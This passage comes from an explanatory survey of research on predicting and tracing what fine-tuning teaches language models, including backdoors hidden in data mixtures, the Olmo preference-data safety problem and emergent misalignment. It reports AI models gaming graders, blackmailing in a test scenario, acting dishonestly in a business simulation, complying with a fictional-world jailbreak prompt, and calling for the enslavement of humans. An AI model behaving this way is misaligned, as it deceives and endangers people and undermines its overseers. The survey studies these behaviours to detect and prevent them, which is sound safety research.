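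The effect also occurs without subliminal learning. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen on 600 requests from a user named Michael, answered with bird names that fell out of use after the 1830s. At most 10% of its replies to Michael then sounded like the nineteenth century. When they added 20,000 requests from other users, answered with bird names still in use, the figure rose to 71.9%. In a third experiment, the training examples showed a model gaming the grading of its work under a system prompt that asked it to. (Developers use such prompts in the hope that the model will misbehave only when told to.) Trained on these examples alone, Qwen gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of general questions under that prompt. The rate was 15.7% when four-fifths of the data was instead ordinary answers to similar tasks under a normal prompt.

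These models are small, and the researchers built the data for the purpose. More often, clean data weakens a harmful signal or makes no difference. Clarke and colleagues cite a study of subliminal learning in which taking a quarter of the data from an unbiased teacher nearly stopped the bias from being passed on. Their regression also doesn't explain why Gemma learned to answer in German without any clean data once it had 50,000 examples. But a few clear cases show that nobody can certify a batch of data as harmless by testing it alone. A company that bought conversations from several suppliers could fine-tune a trial model on each batch, find nothing wrong, and still get a backdoor from the combination. To find the backdoor, it would have to fine-tune the trial model on the final mixture and include test prompts that resemble each supplier's data.

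Earlier training also affects what a model learns from fine-tuning. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about how a model should behave, then fine-tuned them. Two models given identical fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on first. Predicting the result of fine-tuning therefore requires knowing something about the base model as well as the data.

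### Reading the data through the base model

One way to bring in the base model is to run it on the training data and look at its activations. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors for this in 2025. The vector for flattery is the difference between the model's mean activations on flattering and unflattering responses to the same questions, as in the simplest kind of probe. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) computes such a vector at every layer and keeps the one that steers the model most strongly.

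To screen a dataset, a researcher can compare each training response yᵢ with the response y′ᵢ that the model would have given to the same prompt xᵢ:

push = (1/n) Σᵢ [h(xᵢ, yᵢ) − h(xᵢ, y′ᵢ)]·v

where h is the average activation over a response and v is the persona vector, scaled to length 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the company's example replies average 3.1 along the flattery vector and its model's own replies to the same customers average 1.2. The push is then 1.9, and the company should expect training to make the model more flattering. If the model already flattered just as much, the push would be zero even though the data was full of flattery, because the data would have nothing to teach it. Someone who read only the text would miss that distinction.

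As with a probe, the company must have thought of flattery beforehand, and any trait for which it has no vector would go unnoticed.

Liu and colleagues tested whether such vectors can predict the spillover between values. They took 66 values from the constitution that Anthropic wrote for Claude and fine-tuned four base models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on one value at a time. Then they put each model in situations where two values conflict and measured how often it acted on each. If a is how well a model follows some other value before the fine-tuning and a′ is how well it does so afterwards, the effect is

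G = (a′ − a)/(1 − a) if a′ ≥ a, and (a′ − a)/a otherwise

A model that goes from following a value 60% of the time to 80% has closed half of the gap to 100%, so G is 0.5.

The forecast for each pair of values is the similarity between their two representations. When the representations came from a text-embedding model given descriptions of the values, the forecasts' rank correlation with G was only 0.05. The best activation-based methods reached 0.45. Part of this improvement came from using examples of behaviour instead of descriptions, since the same text-embedding model did substantially better when given example responses. Using activations improved the forecasts further.

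The theoretical maximum correlation was 0.89, so most of the pattern is still unexplained. This limit is below 1 because the similarity between two values is the same in both directions, while training on honesty may affect kindness more than the reverse. These correlations aren't comparable with those of Hunter and colleagues, who used different traits and tests. But both studies found that models resemble one another. The similarities between persona vectors had an average correlation of 0.84 across the models and training methods that Liu and colleagues compared, and Hunter and colleagues found that one model's spillover is the best predictor of another's.

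### Simulating fine-tuning by steering

Persona vectors can't be much help with the owl numbers unless someone already suspects owls. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, propose a method that starts from the data and does not need a vector for the trait:

1. Run the base model on each training example and record the activation at the last token, at every layer.
2. Average these over the dataset to get one vector m per layer.
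3. Ask the base model ordinary test questions, such as what its favourite animal is, while adding αm to its activations, where α sets the strength.
4. Count how often the suspect answer appears and use that as the forecast.

No weights change. The researchers hypothesize that pushing the model in the direction of the average training example will have roughly the same effect as training.

One test of the method used datasets that transmit a preference without mentioning it. After fine-tuning on one of them, Qwen2.5-32B named the panda as its favourite animal 63.4% of the time. The method had predicted 23.2%, while a keyword search and GPT-4o's judgement of the text both gave 0%. Those two zeros were almost guaranteed, because people and language models had already removed every example that seemed related to the target. The method's forecast was much too low, but it indicated a change that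 nobody could have found by reading the data.

The results for a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, show both the promise of the method and its problems.

| Preference | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

Two forecasts were close, the one for Reagan had the right direction but was far off in size, and the one for New York was completely wrong. Fine-tuning on normal data, with no hidden preference, also cut New York's share, to 0.8%. The collapse was therefore mostly a general effect of fine-tuning, like the drift that Hunter and colleagues measured, and an average of the data's activations would not obviously capture such an effect.

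The forecasts also depend partly on the outcome, because Wang and colleagues tried values of α from 0 to 8 and reported the best result. Someone making a real forecast doesn't know which value will work best, and the choice matters a lot. In one test with Reagan, using 32 training examples, the forecast was 18.8% at α = 1, 21.4% at α = 2 and 3.2% at α = 3, where the model had started to write nonsense. A fair test would choose α on some datasets and then use that value on others.

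Every example in each of these datasets carried the hidden preference, and Wang and colleagues expect mixed datasets to be harder. The average over a mixture is the weighted average of its parts, so in a set of 5,000 suspect lists and 100,000 clean ones, the suspect lists would contribute less than 5% of the vector. The method would therefore predict that dilution weakens the effect, whereas Clarke and colleagues found that dilution created an effect in this situation.

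### Which kind of inspection this is

These activation-based methods fall between studying the training procedure and studying the trained network. They run before fine-tuning and examine the data and the base model, which are both part of the training procedure. But they use the same tools that researchers use on trained networks. Screening data with a persona vector means applying a linear probe to the base model, and Wang and colleagues' method is a form of steering.

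It is hard to predict what a model will learn without examining the model itself, because the effect of the data depends on the network that learns from it. For example, training on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for owls can give a student model the same preference, but apparently only if the student shares the teacher's starting weights. The numbers alone are therefore not enough to predict what a student will learn from them. Studying how a network learns, as Lillicrap and Kording advise, still requires examining the network, because fine-tuning starts from one that is already trained, and the better forecasts come from measuring it.

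These tools have their usual weaknesses when researchers use them before fine-tuning. A vector made from one kind of flattery may not work for another, and steering may change a model's behavior through a different mechanism than training does. Researchers also still have to check whether the predictions were right, because none of these methods involves examining the fine-tuned model.

For small models, it is often easier to skip the forecast and just fine-tune the model. On a single GPU, Wang and colleagues' method took 449 seconds to predict the panda preference in Qwen3-14B, while fine-tuning took 2,519 seconds. For an extra half hour, a developer gets a real model to test, including for side effects that nobody thought to forecast. Forecasts would be far more useful for training runs that last weeks, but the largest models in these two activation-based studies had only about 32 billion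 parameters.

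## Tracing a learned behaviour back to its training examples

A developer who finds an unwanted behaviour in a fine-tuned model can look for the training examples that caused it, which researchers call data attribution. This avoids one difficulty of forecasting, because the developer already knows which behaviour to explain.

The most direct test is to retrain the model without a given example and see whether the behaviour changes. But if the company had fine-tuned its flattering assistant on 100,000 conversations, testing each one would take 100,000 training runs, and removing a single conversation would usually make no visible difference. Researchers therefore estimate each example's effect first and retrain only to check the estimates.

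### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how much a behaviour would change without a particular training example. Let f(θ) measure the behaviour of a model with weights θ. For flattery, f could be the log-probability of a flattering reply minus that of a frank one. If training minimised the average loss over n examples, the contribution of example z is approximately

influence(z) = −(1/n) ∇f(θ) · H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

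- ∇L(z, θ) is the gradient of the example's loss. With the minus sign, it gives the direction in which the example pushes the weights.
- H is the curvature of the average loss, or how sharply the loss rises as the weights move. Its inverse turns the push into a movement, which is large where the other examples barely constrain the weights and small where they hold them tightly.
- ∇f(θ) is the gradient of the behaviour, which gives the effect of that movement on flattery.

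A positive score means that the example made the model flatter more.

Suppose a model has just two weights, a and b, and its tendency to flatter is a + b. It has 100 training examples, of which 90 affect only a and ten affect only b. Each has a target y and a loss of ½(a − y)² or ½(b − y)², so training sets each weight to the average of its targets. The curvature is 0.9 for a and 0.1 for b. Now take one example of each kind whose target is 1 above the trained weight, so that both have a gradient of −1:

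- influence of the example for a = (1/100) × (1/0.9) × 1 ≈ 0.011
- influence of the example for b = (1/100) × (1/0.1) × 1 = 0.1

Both examples have gradients of the same size, but the second has nine times the influence because only nine other examples constrain b. Retraining without the first example would lower flattery by 1/89 (0.0112), and retraining without the second would lower it by 1/9 (0.111), so the estimates are close.

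The formula's predictions are less accurate for groups of examples. If five of the ten targets for b are 1 above the weight and five are 1 below, the formula predicts that removing the higher five will lower flattery by 0.5. Flattery actually falls by 1, because removing half the examples also changes the curvature, which the formula treats as fixed.

Nobody can compute H exactly for a large model, because it has a row and a column for every weight. For an 8-billion-parameter model, that means 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries. Grosse, Bae and colleagues made the calculation feasible for models with up to 52 billion parameters in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023). They ignored interactions between layers, and within each layer they built the curvature from two much smaller matrices. They also added a constant to the curvature, because dividing by a value near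 zero would produce enormous scores. To avoid computing a gradient for every pretraining document, they used a fast text search to shortlist candidates.

Any of these shortcuts can change which examples rank highest. The main test of a ranking is to delete the top-ranked examples, retrain from the same base model, and compare the result with a model retrained after deleting the same number of examples at random. This is rarely possible for pretraining but often practical for fine-tuning.

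### Learning the effects from many training runs

Ilyas and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, made retraining the basis of the estimate. They trained models on many random subsets of a dataset, measured each model's output on a chosen test example, and fitted a linear regression. For a subset S, the prediction is

f(S) ≈ w₀ + Σ wᵢ, summed over the examples i in S

Each weight wᵢ is the effect of including example i, averaged over many random choices of the other examples. This method requires no assumptions about curvature and averages out the effects of the random seed. Ilyas and colleagues needed hundreds of thousands of training runs, which was feasible because their models were small image classifiers.

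Treating whole batches of data as the units would take much less computation. If the company's conversations came from 20 suppliers, it could fine-tune a small model 200 times, each time on data from a random selection of suppliers, and estimate only 21 numbers, which are a baseline and one effect per supplier. But adding up separate effects would miss interactions between batches. In the experiment by Clarke and colleagues, the lists of numbers with a hidden signal for German had no visible effect until the researchers added unrelated clean lists. The regression would account for this only if someone thought to include a term for that combination.

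### A safety problem in Olmo's training data

The research institute Ai2 publishes the weights, training data, recipes and intermediate checkpoints of its Olmo models. Its preference dataset, Dolci, contains about 260,000 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected response. In September 2026, Ai2 described how the interpretability company Goodfire used this material to trace unwanted behaviour back to individual examples. Preference training improved Olmo's general capabilities but made it more willing to comply with harmful requests, such as those for dangerous instructions presented as part of a story.

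Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, explain the method. For their main test of its predictions they used Llama-3.1-8B, which they had first fine-tuned on Dolci's supervised examples:

1. They ran the model on the preferred and rejected responses and recorded which sparse-autoencoder features were active.
2. They grouped features that tend to be active together, and grouped pairs of responses with similar content.
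3. Within each group of pairs, they measured whether a group of features was more common in the preferred responses, compared with the rest of the dataset.
4. They trained the model on the preferences and checked whether those features had become more common in its own answers.

The predictions explained 90% of the variation in how much the groups of features changed (R² = 0.9). A version that made separate predictions for particular kinds of prompt explained 58%. This is harder because one kind often makes up only about 0.1% of the data. The researchers measured the changes on prompts from Dolci, so neither figure measures how well the method predicts behaviour on unfamiliar prompts.

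Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* gives an example of the pairs behind the safety problem. The prompt describes "Cyberia", a fictional world without ethics, and asks a rogue AI to find a dealer for some substance. The preferred response complies, and the rejected one refuses. After training on such pairs, the model tried to help with a thriller about a character who had illegally made his Glock fully automatic, a request it had previously refused. Goodfire reports that a model trained on the corrected dataset refused the thriller request and had a similar gain in performance.

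Goodfire studied OLMo 2 7B, which had also learned from preference training to comply with certain harmful requests, and used a probe to flag the preference pairs responsible. Retraining without those pairs reduced the harmful behaviour by 63% and left general performance intact. The probe worked better than gradient-based attribution or a language-model judge and, once trained, cost a tenth as much to use. Keeping the flagged pairs but swapping their labels, so that the rejected response became the preferred one, reduced the behaviour by 78%.

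The 63% figure is the better measure of how much of the behaviour the model learned from the flagged pairs, because swapping the labels also gives the model new examples of refusing. The remaining 37% must have come from pairs the probe missed or from something other than individual pairs.

The search of Dolci also found behaviours that nobody had thought to test for. In one group of pairs, the prompts asked for fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish, and the preferred responses described this in vivid detail. From another group, the model learned to add links to responses on sensitive topics, and almost all the links were invented. Sycophancy stayed about the same overall, but the model began to praise users who asked pseudo-profound questions about physics, a change that an average sycophancy score would have hidden. Goodfire, which is building the method into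 a product, could only partly correct the invented links and the praise for physics questions.

To check the method against a known answer, Bhalla and colleagues planted traits in 5% of the data. One made the model mention goblins in about half its answers. Four corrections made the planted traits less common. Deleting individual tokens was less reliable for broad traits like formality than for goblins, presumably because no particular word makes a reply formal.

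### When removing examples doesn't help

Google DeepMind found that most safety-relevant properties of its Gemini models seem to come from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, with little from reinforcement learning. When Engels and Nanda deleted the fine-tuning examples that displayed an unwanted trait, the trait often remained.

To find out why, they varied the teacher model that wrote the example answers. They took 10,000 prompts from Olmo's supervised data and fine-tuned the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on them several times. One set of answers was Olmo's original one, which QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 had written, and the others came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1. They then measured three traits:

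- Date confusion is the share of responses in which the model doubts that it is really 2026, when it has to summarise documents from that year.
- Blackmail is how often the model blackmails someone in a contrived scenario.
- Negative emotion is the intensity of the distress or anger it expresses after a user repeatedly tells it that it is wrong.

Students trained on Gemini's answers picked up date confusion and blackmail, while students trained on Olmo's answers to the same prompts did not. With the other teachers too, students tended to show more of a trait when their teacher had more of it. Negative emotion barely depended on the teacher, but it fell when Gemini's prompts were replaced with Olmo's. So one trait may come mainly from the answers and another mainly from the prompts.

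Engels and Nanda then looked for the prompts that mattered. For date confusion, they picked out the 734 prompts where either teacher's answer mentioned a date:

| Answers to those 734 prompts | Answers to the other prompts | Date confusion |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | Olmo's | Present |
| Olmo's | Gemini's | Absent |
| None (prompts dropped) | Gemini's | Present |

Blackmail followed the same pattern with the 540 prompts where an answer involved role-play.

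Gemini's answers to those prompts are sufficient to cause the trait (first row) but not necessary, since its other answers can cause it too (last row). The same problem occurs in activation patching, where disabling one of two redundant heads changes nothing. Replacing the answers, rather than just removing them, works presumably because the new ones show the model how to handle a recent date, which outweighs whatever it picks up from the rest of the data.

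Engels and Nanda point out that influence functions and similar methods usually estimate the effect of removing a small amount of data. This is a serious limitation when any large enough part of the dataset can produce a trait, because every example may then get a score near zero even though the dataset as a whole causes the trait.

The Olmo safety problem was easier to fix by filtering than Gemini's date confusion, perhaps because the safety problem depended on pairs that explicitly rewarded compliance over refusal. The date confusion seems to be consistent with much of what Gemini writes. Engels and Nanda don't know which properties of the answers left after filtering carry the traits. They doubt that subliminal learning explains the result, because the teacher and student started from different weights. Their blackmail results are harder to interpret than those on date confusion, since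 their comparison model, Olmo, probably wasn't capable enough to notice the opportunity for blackmail.

### A trait spread thinly through the data

Attribution may still reveal a trait that no single training example displays. Rosser and colleagues tested this on Phantom Transfer, a setup where researchers instruct a teacher model to favour something and have it answer ordinary requests. Filters remove every answer that hints at the preference, but a student model trained on the rest still acquires it. Rosser and colleagues' method, GradDiff, identified the hidden trait without being given a list of candidate traits.

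The details here come from Barlark's *Researchers Find the Ghost, Admit It Only Haunts the Lab* (2026), an AI-written summary, so they are less certain than the other figures in this section. The preferences were for Ronald Reagan, Catholicism, Stalin and the UK, and each of 4,000 poisoned answers had a clean counterpart. GradDiff's labels for the four datasets were US politics, devotional language, Soviet history and British spelling. A similar method that compared activations gave labels less obviously connected to the preferences, plausibly because an activation reflects everything in a text, while a gradient reflects only what the model would have to change to predict that text better.

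Rosser and colleagues also tested ways to select the most harmful answers once the trait was known. They replaced 1% of the poisoned answers with clean ones and retrained the student:

| How they chose the answers to replace | How often the student mentioned the target |
|---|---|
| No replacement | 63% |
| At random | 61% |
| Language-model judge | 54% |
| MAGIC, an existing attribution method | 37% |
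| SwapMagic, their own method | 31% |

If these figures are right, a trait that nobody can see in the text may depend heavily on a few examples. According to Barlark, the researchers warn that their methods were expensive to run and that Phantom Transfer is an unrealistically favourable test. Researchers rarely have a clean counterpart for every suspect answer, though a developer could create a substitute by having another teacher model answer the same prompts.

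### Dishonesty in Claude Opus 4.7

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes a commercial example. Anthropic had trained the model's predecessor, Opus 4.7, in business skills and in resisting adversarial agents. It found that this training had inadvertently contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty, and removed it for Opus 4.8.

The effect of the change showed in Vending-Bench 2, a simulation in which a model starts with $500 and runs a vending-machine business for a year. The testing company Andon Labs found no clear instances in Opus 4.8 of the concerning behaviour it had seen in some earlier models. But Opus 4.8 was easier to scam and worse at negotiating. At the "max" effort setting, it finished with $2,992, compared with $10,937 for Opus 4.7, and at the "high" setting it finished with $5,787, compared with $7,971. Anthropic says it is working on training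 that would restore the business skills without the dishonesty.

Ye and colleagues describe the cause as a dataset, but Anthropic refers only to "training" and mentions the case while discussing the effects of different training environments. The cause may therefore have been a set of reinforcement-learning tasks with no example answers to inspect. Anthropic doesn't say how it identified the cause or how large the effect was. Comparing the two models doesn't isolate the effect of the business training, because Opus 4.8 probably differed from Opus 4.7 in many other ways. Isolating it would require retraining Opus 4.7 with only the business training left out.

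### What a list of examples leaves open

Even a successful retraining check applies only to the base model and data mixture it used. The "Cyberia" pair would change little in a model that already played along with such requests, and its effect could differ if the dataset contained more refusals.

Knowing which examples produced a behaviour also doesn't show what the model learned from them. Pairs like the "Cyberia" one could teach a model that a fictional setting excuses anything, or that it should refuse less often. Both lessons fit the pairs, so attribution could produce the same list of examples for either. The lessons lead to different behaviour when someone makes a harmful request without a story around it. A developer could test the model on such requests, or use activation patching to see whether its representation of fiction causes it to comply.

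All of this requires access to the training data, which outsiders rarely have. Leon Bergen, one of the Goodfire researchers, told Ai2 that because the Olmo pipeline is reproducible, his team "didn't have to guess" which part of it caused an effect. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes how the same openness allowed two researchers to use influence functions to investigate where a model's social reasoning comes from. Someone who has only the weights of a base model and its fine-tuned version can compare the two, but can't remove the suspect examples and retrain.

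The company has its own customer conversations and can retrain the model leaving out any of them. But if it started from a model whose earlier training data is private, it can't trace any flattery already in that model back to training examples.

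## Emergent misalignment, a case studied from both the data and the network

In early 2025, researchers found that fine-tuning a chat model to write insecure code could also make it praise Nazis and suggest crimes in conversations unrelated to code. They named this emergent misalignment. Many groups have since studied it using the same few datasets, some by varying the training and others by examining the network, so the two approaches can be compared more directly than usual.

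Jan Betley and colleagues at the nonprofit Truthful AI discovered the effect by accident, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025). They were testing how well models can describe themselves, and had fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with answers that contained undisclosed security flaws. Asked to rate itself out of 100, the model gave its code 15 for security and itself 40 for alignment. The alignment score made them suspicious. The model refused to provide a napalm recipe, but harmless questions, such as what it would wish for, led to answers about killing or enslaving people.

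The size of the effect depends on the questions and the model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) notes that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a set of 48. Ordinary GPT-4o almost never gave such answers. The effect was weaker in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and GPT-4o mini showed it only when the prompt asked for code. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) lists GPT-4o and an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, as the most strongly affected.

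### The same code with a different request

Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control datasets, described in *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). The first paired the same requests with secure code. The second kept the insecure answers, but the users explicitly asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. Neither dataset made models broadly misaligned. Betley and colleagues suggested that the second dataset was harmless because a well-meaning assistant could have written its answers.

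Sorting the data by topic, or scanning the answers for security flaws, would have made the original dataset and the teaching version look equally dangerous. Judging by topic can also make harmful data look safe. *Position* (2026), which calls for stronger evidence in misalignment research, reports fine-tuning a model on odd but harmless preferences. Of the model's coherent answers, 5.9% were misaligned after training on unusual aesthetic tastes and 4.5% after training on scatological tastes.

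The format of the training data also affects misalignment. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, produced two versions of each of three datasets with the same content, one as requests for advice or ordinary chat and the other as code. The code versions caused 52.5% less misalignment on average.

Models trained on the teaching control can still become misaligned. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on it and found almost no misalignment on the standard questions, but 7.1% of answers were misaligned when the same questions were placed within text about preparing class materials. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with or without that text. The legitimate request had apparently confined the misalignment to prompts that resembled the training data. GPT-4o hardly showed this effect (0.3%). In a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, Nadaf found no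 advantage for the teaching version. After training on it, 4.5–8.0% of answers were misaligned, compared with 1.8–5.2% after training on the original.

Soligo, Turner and colleagues report in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* that experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict emergent misalignment. They argue that a model can learn to misbehave only in the narrow domain it was trained on, but that learning to misbehave everywhere is a more stable and efficient solution. If so, reading the training examples more carefully would not have been enough to predict it, because it depends partly on which solutions are easiest to learn.

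### A toxic character in GPT-4o

At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause inside the network. They first showed that the effect isn't specific to code. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of bad advice about health, law or car maintenance also made it broadly misaligned, while good advice on the same subjects didn't. They then compared the models before and after fine-tuning, using a sparse autoencoder trained on activations from GPT-4o's pretraining data:

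1. They ran both models on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misaligned answers and recorded how active each of the autoencoder's 2.1 million features was.
2. They kept the 1,000 features whose average activation had risen most.
3. They steered with each of these, looking for features that made the original model misaligned when added and made the fine-tuned models behave better when subtracted. They limited the strength so that at most 10% of answers became incoherent.
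4. They read the texts on which the best ten features were most active.

The strongest of these features is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so Wang and colleagues call it "toxic persona". Several others respond to sarcasm, including long passages of satirical bad advice. In the researchers' main comparison, the rise in the toxic persona feature's activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones.

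Their explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character. Strengthening a character who gives terrible advice makes the fine-tuning answers more probable, which lowers the training loss, but it also brings out the character's other bad habits. When they used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model for bad answers, its written reasoning sometimes mentioned taking on a "bad boy persona", which gives the explanation some support.

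### Small adapters and a shared direction

Wang and colleagues also summarise two studies from the same period. In one, Turner and colleagues reproduced emergent misalignment in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters, and found that a rank-1 LoRA adapter on a single weight matrix was enough to cause it. When they fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous extreme-sports recommendations, it gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, while 99% of its answers stayed coherent.

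A rank-1 adapter acts along a single direction, which suggested that a single direction might also underlie the misaligned behaviour. Soligo and colleagues found one by subtracting a misaligned model's mean activation on aligned answers from its mean activation on misaligned ones. Adding this direction to the original model made it misaligned, and removing it from various fine-tuned models made them more aligned. Directions from models trained on different datasets mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8.

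### What the network evidence establishes

Misalignment can be decoded from activations, but any fine-tuning shifts some features. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) controls for this by comparing the misaligned model with one fine-tuned on good answers from the same domain, which cancels changes caused by the subject matter alone.

The steering experiments show that certain directions can cause misalignment. Nadaf tested whether a model needs them to become misaligned. Before any harmful training, he had a Qwen model process identical responses under two instructions, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious. He used the differences in activations to define a small subspace, which he then removed from the activations throughout fine-tuning. This reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random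 subspace left it at 27.5%.

However, the model also stopped learning the bad advice it was being trained to give, so removing the subspace may have blocked bad advice of every kind instead of only stopping its spread. When Nadaf removed the subspace from a model that was already misaligned, 64% of the misalignment remained. The model may express the misalignment by other routes, or an edit made after training may be weaker than one made during training.

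Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, used patching to look for the components involved in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. They fine-tuned it separately on the three kinds of bad advice and, for each version, picked the five attention heads that did most to move activations in the misaligned direction. Three heads were the same in all three versions. They then replaced the outputs of each version's five heads with the original model's:

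| Training data | Misaligned answers | After replacing the five heads | After replacing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The test used only nine prompts, but it provides causal evidence about particular components, which steering alone doesn't. It doesn't describe a complete circuit, because it leaves out the MLPs and the connections between heads.

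The best evidence suggests that fine-tuning produces emergent misalignment by using something the model already had. Nadaf extracted his subspace before fine-tuning, and adding it to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. Wang and colleagues found similar levels of emergent misalignment in a version of GPT-4o without safety training, so the effect doesn't depend on safety training. But Nadaf's starting model had already been through instruction tuning, so his experiment can't show whether the structure came from pretraining. An autoencoder trained on GPT-4o's pretraining data also describes every change in terms of old features, so it could easily miss a new one.

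### Doubts about a single direction

The shared direction may be less general than it first appeared. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model on several datasets and compared the resulting directions. The directions for medical and financial advice had an average cosine similarity of 0.77, but the directions for medical advice and insecure code were nearly unrelated, with a cosine similarity of −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction cut its misalignment from 4.48% to 1.30%, while removing the insecure-code direction from the same model raised it to 15.28%.

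The studies that found strong sharing mostly compared models trained on bad advice. Haseeb and Tahir's three heads came from such a comparison, as did Nadaf's finding that three fine-tuned models had moved in nearly the same direction. These results therefore don't answer the objection. Nadaf's original subspaces did overlap between code and the advice domains, but they came from telling a model to be reckless, not from training it on insecure code.

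The toxic persona feature, however, became more active in GPT-4o after training on either code or advice. Both findings could be right. A difference between average activations includes everything that distinguishes bad answers from good ones, including style and subject, so two such directions can be nearly unrelated even if both models rely on the same feature. This is only a possibility, because the experiments used different models.

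The models' behaviour also suggests more than one underlying change. Wang and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention wanting control, while those trained on bad advice more often gave harmful advice. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) tracked eight kinds of misaligned behaviour across 8 models and 13 datasets, and found that models with similar overall rates could differ greatly in how often they showed each kind. A single direction could account for the overall rate and still miss these differences.

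Li and colleagues go further and reject the idea of a general evil persona. In their fine-tuned models, prompts closer to the training data got more evil answers, with an average correlation of −0.745 between distance and evilness. When they instead instructed models to be evil, the average correlation was −0.08. But the correlations for instructed models ranged from −0.66 to +0.69, and in Olmo, instruction and fine-tuning gave nearly the same result. A persona that becomes more active in familiar contexts would also fit their data, and Dubiński and colleagues propose something like this with their "conditional personas".

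In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) repeatedly misaligned and realigned models. They found that abrupt changes in the LoRA weights, which earlier work had treated as a sign of emergent misalignment, didn't consistently match changes in behaviour. Realignment also seemed rapid, but this effect largely disappeared once they controlled for the length of the training responses.

### Predicting the spread from the training domain

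Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found a regularity that requires no access to activations. They fine-tuned five models on unsafe or sycophantic answers in one domain, then measured how often each trait appeared there and in other domains. Across many training settings, the rates followed

Φ⁻¹(p_out) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(p_in)

where p_in is the rate in the training domain and p_out the rate in another. Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The slope β describes how strongly the trait spreads.

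Suppose α is −3 and β is 0.5, which are invented numbers. If training makes 50% of answers unsafe in the training domain, the predicted rate in other domains is Φ(−3), or 0.1%. At 93% the predicted rate is 1.2%, and at 99.9% it is 7.3%. Most of the rise in unsafe answers in other domains can therefore come from the last few percentage points in the training domain.

This might explain a result in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), where models had learned 93% of the insecure-code skill on average before misalignment appeared, so developers could stop training early and keep most of the skill. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) also found that misalignment generally rose as the training loss fell, and that changing the learning schedule made little difference.

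For each pair of domains, a single line fitted all five models well (R² of at least 0.9 in 14 pairs). Mukherjee and colleagues then predicted each model's results from a line fitted to the other four. The median R² was 0.94 for sycophancy but only 0.67 for unsafe advice. Olmo was an exception in one pair, where its slope was 0.16 and the other models' slopes ranged from 0.39 to 0.66.

Changing the LoRA rank or the weight decay (a penalty on large weights) hardly altered the slope, so these changes reduced the spread of unsafe advice mainly by weakening what the model learned. Training only the last three layers did lower the slope. The steering results didn't explain this, because steering worked best in the middle layers and its slopes showed no consistent trend with depth. As with editing facts, finding where an intervention worked best didn't show how training at different layers would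 affect the behaviour.

Sycophancy appeared at about the same rate in other domains as in the one used for training, whichever layers were trained. If the company with the flattering assistant finds that it flatters customers in 60% of conversations about broadband, the company should therefore expect a rate near 60% on other subjects. It can make this estimate without examining the model's activations.

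But forecasting with the line takes more than the training data. Someone has to train the model, measure the trait in the training domain, and already have a line from other models tested in both domains. Mukherjee and colleagues also mostly studied the spread from one kind of advice to another, which is a smaller leap than from writing insecure code to calling for humanity's enslavement.

Li and colleagues can partly predict, before training, how evil a fine-tuned model's answers will be. They average the base model's activations over the training prompts and measure how far each test prompt lies from that average. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, this distance had an average correlation of −0.73 with how evil the answers were. They grouped the prompts into bins of up to 20 and reported the best layer, so predictions for individual prompts are probably less accurate.

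The measure also can't show whether training will do harm, because it uses only the prompts. The secure and insecure datasets have the same prompts, so they would give identical distances. The measure can indicate where misalignment will appear if the answers are bad enough to cause it.

### Whether activations gave an earlier warning

Researchers discovered emergent misalignment through behaviour tests and examined the network afterwards. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their task was easier because they already knew the misbehaviour and had prompts that produced it. They also repeated the first part of their search using the fine-tuning data instead of those prompts. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the 100 features that rose most. An investigator reading that list might have become suspicious.

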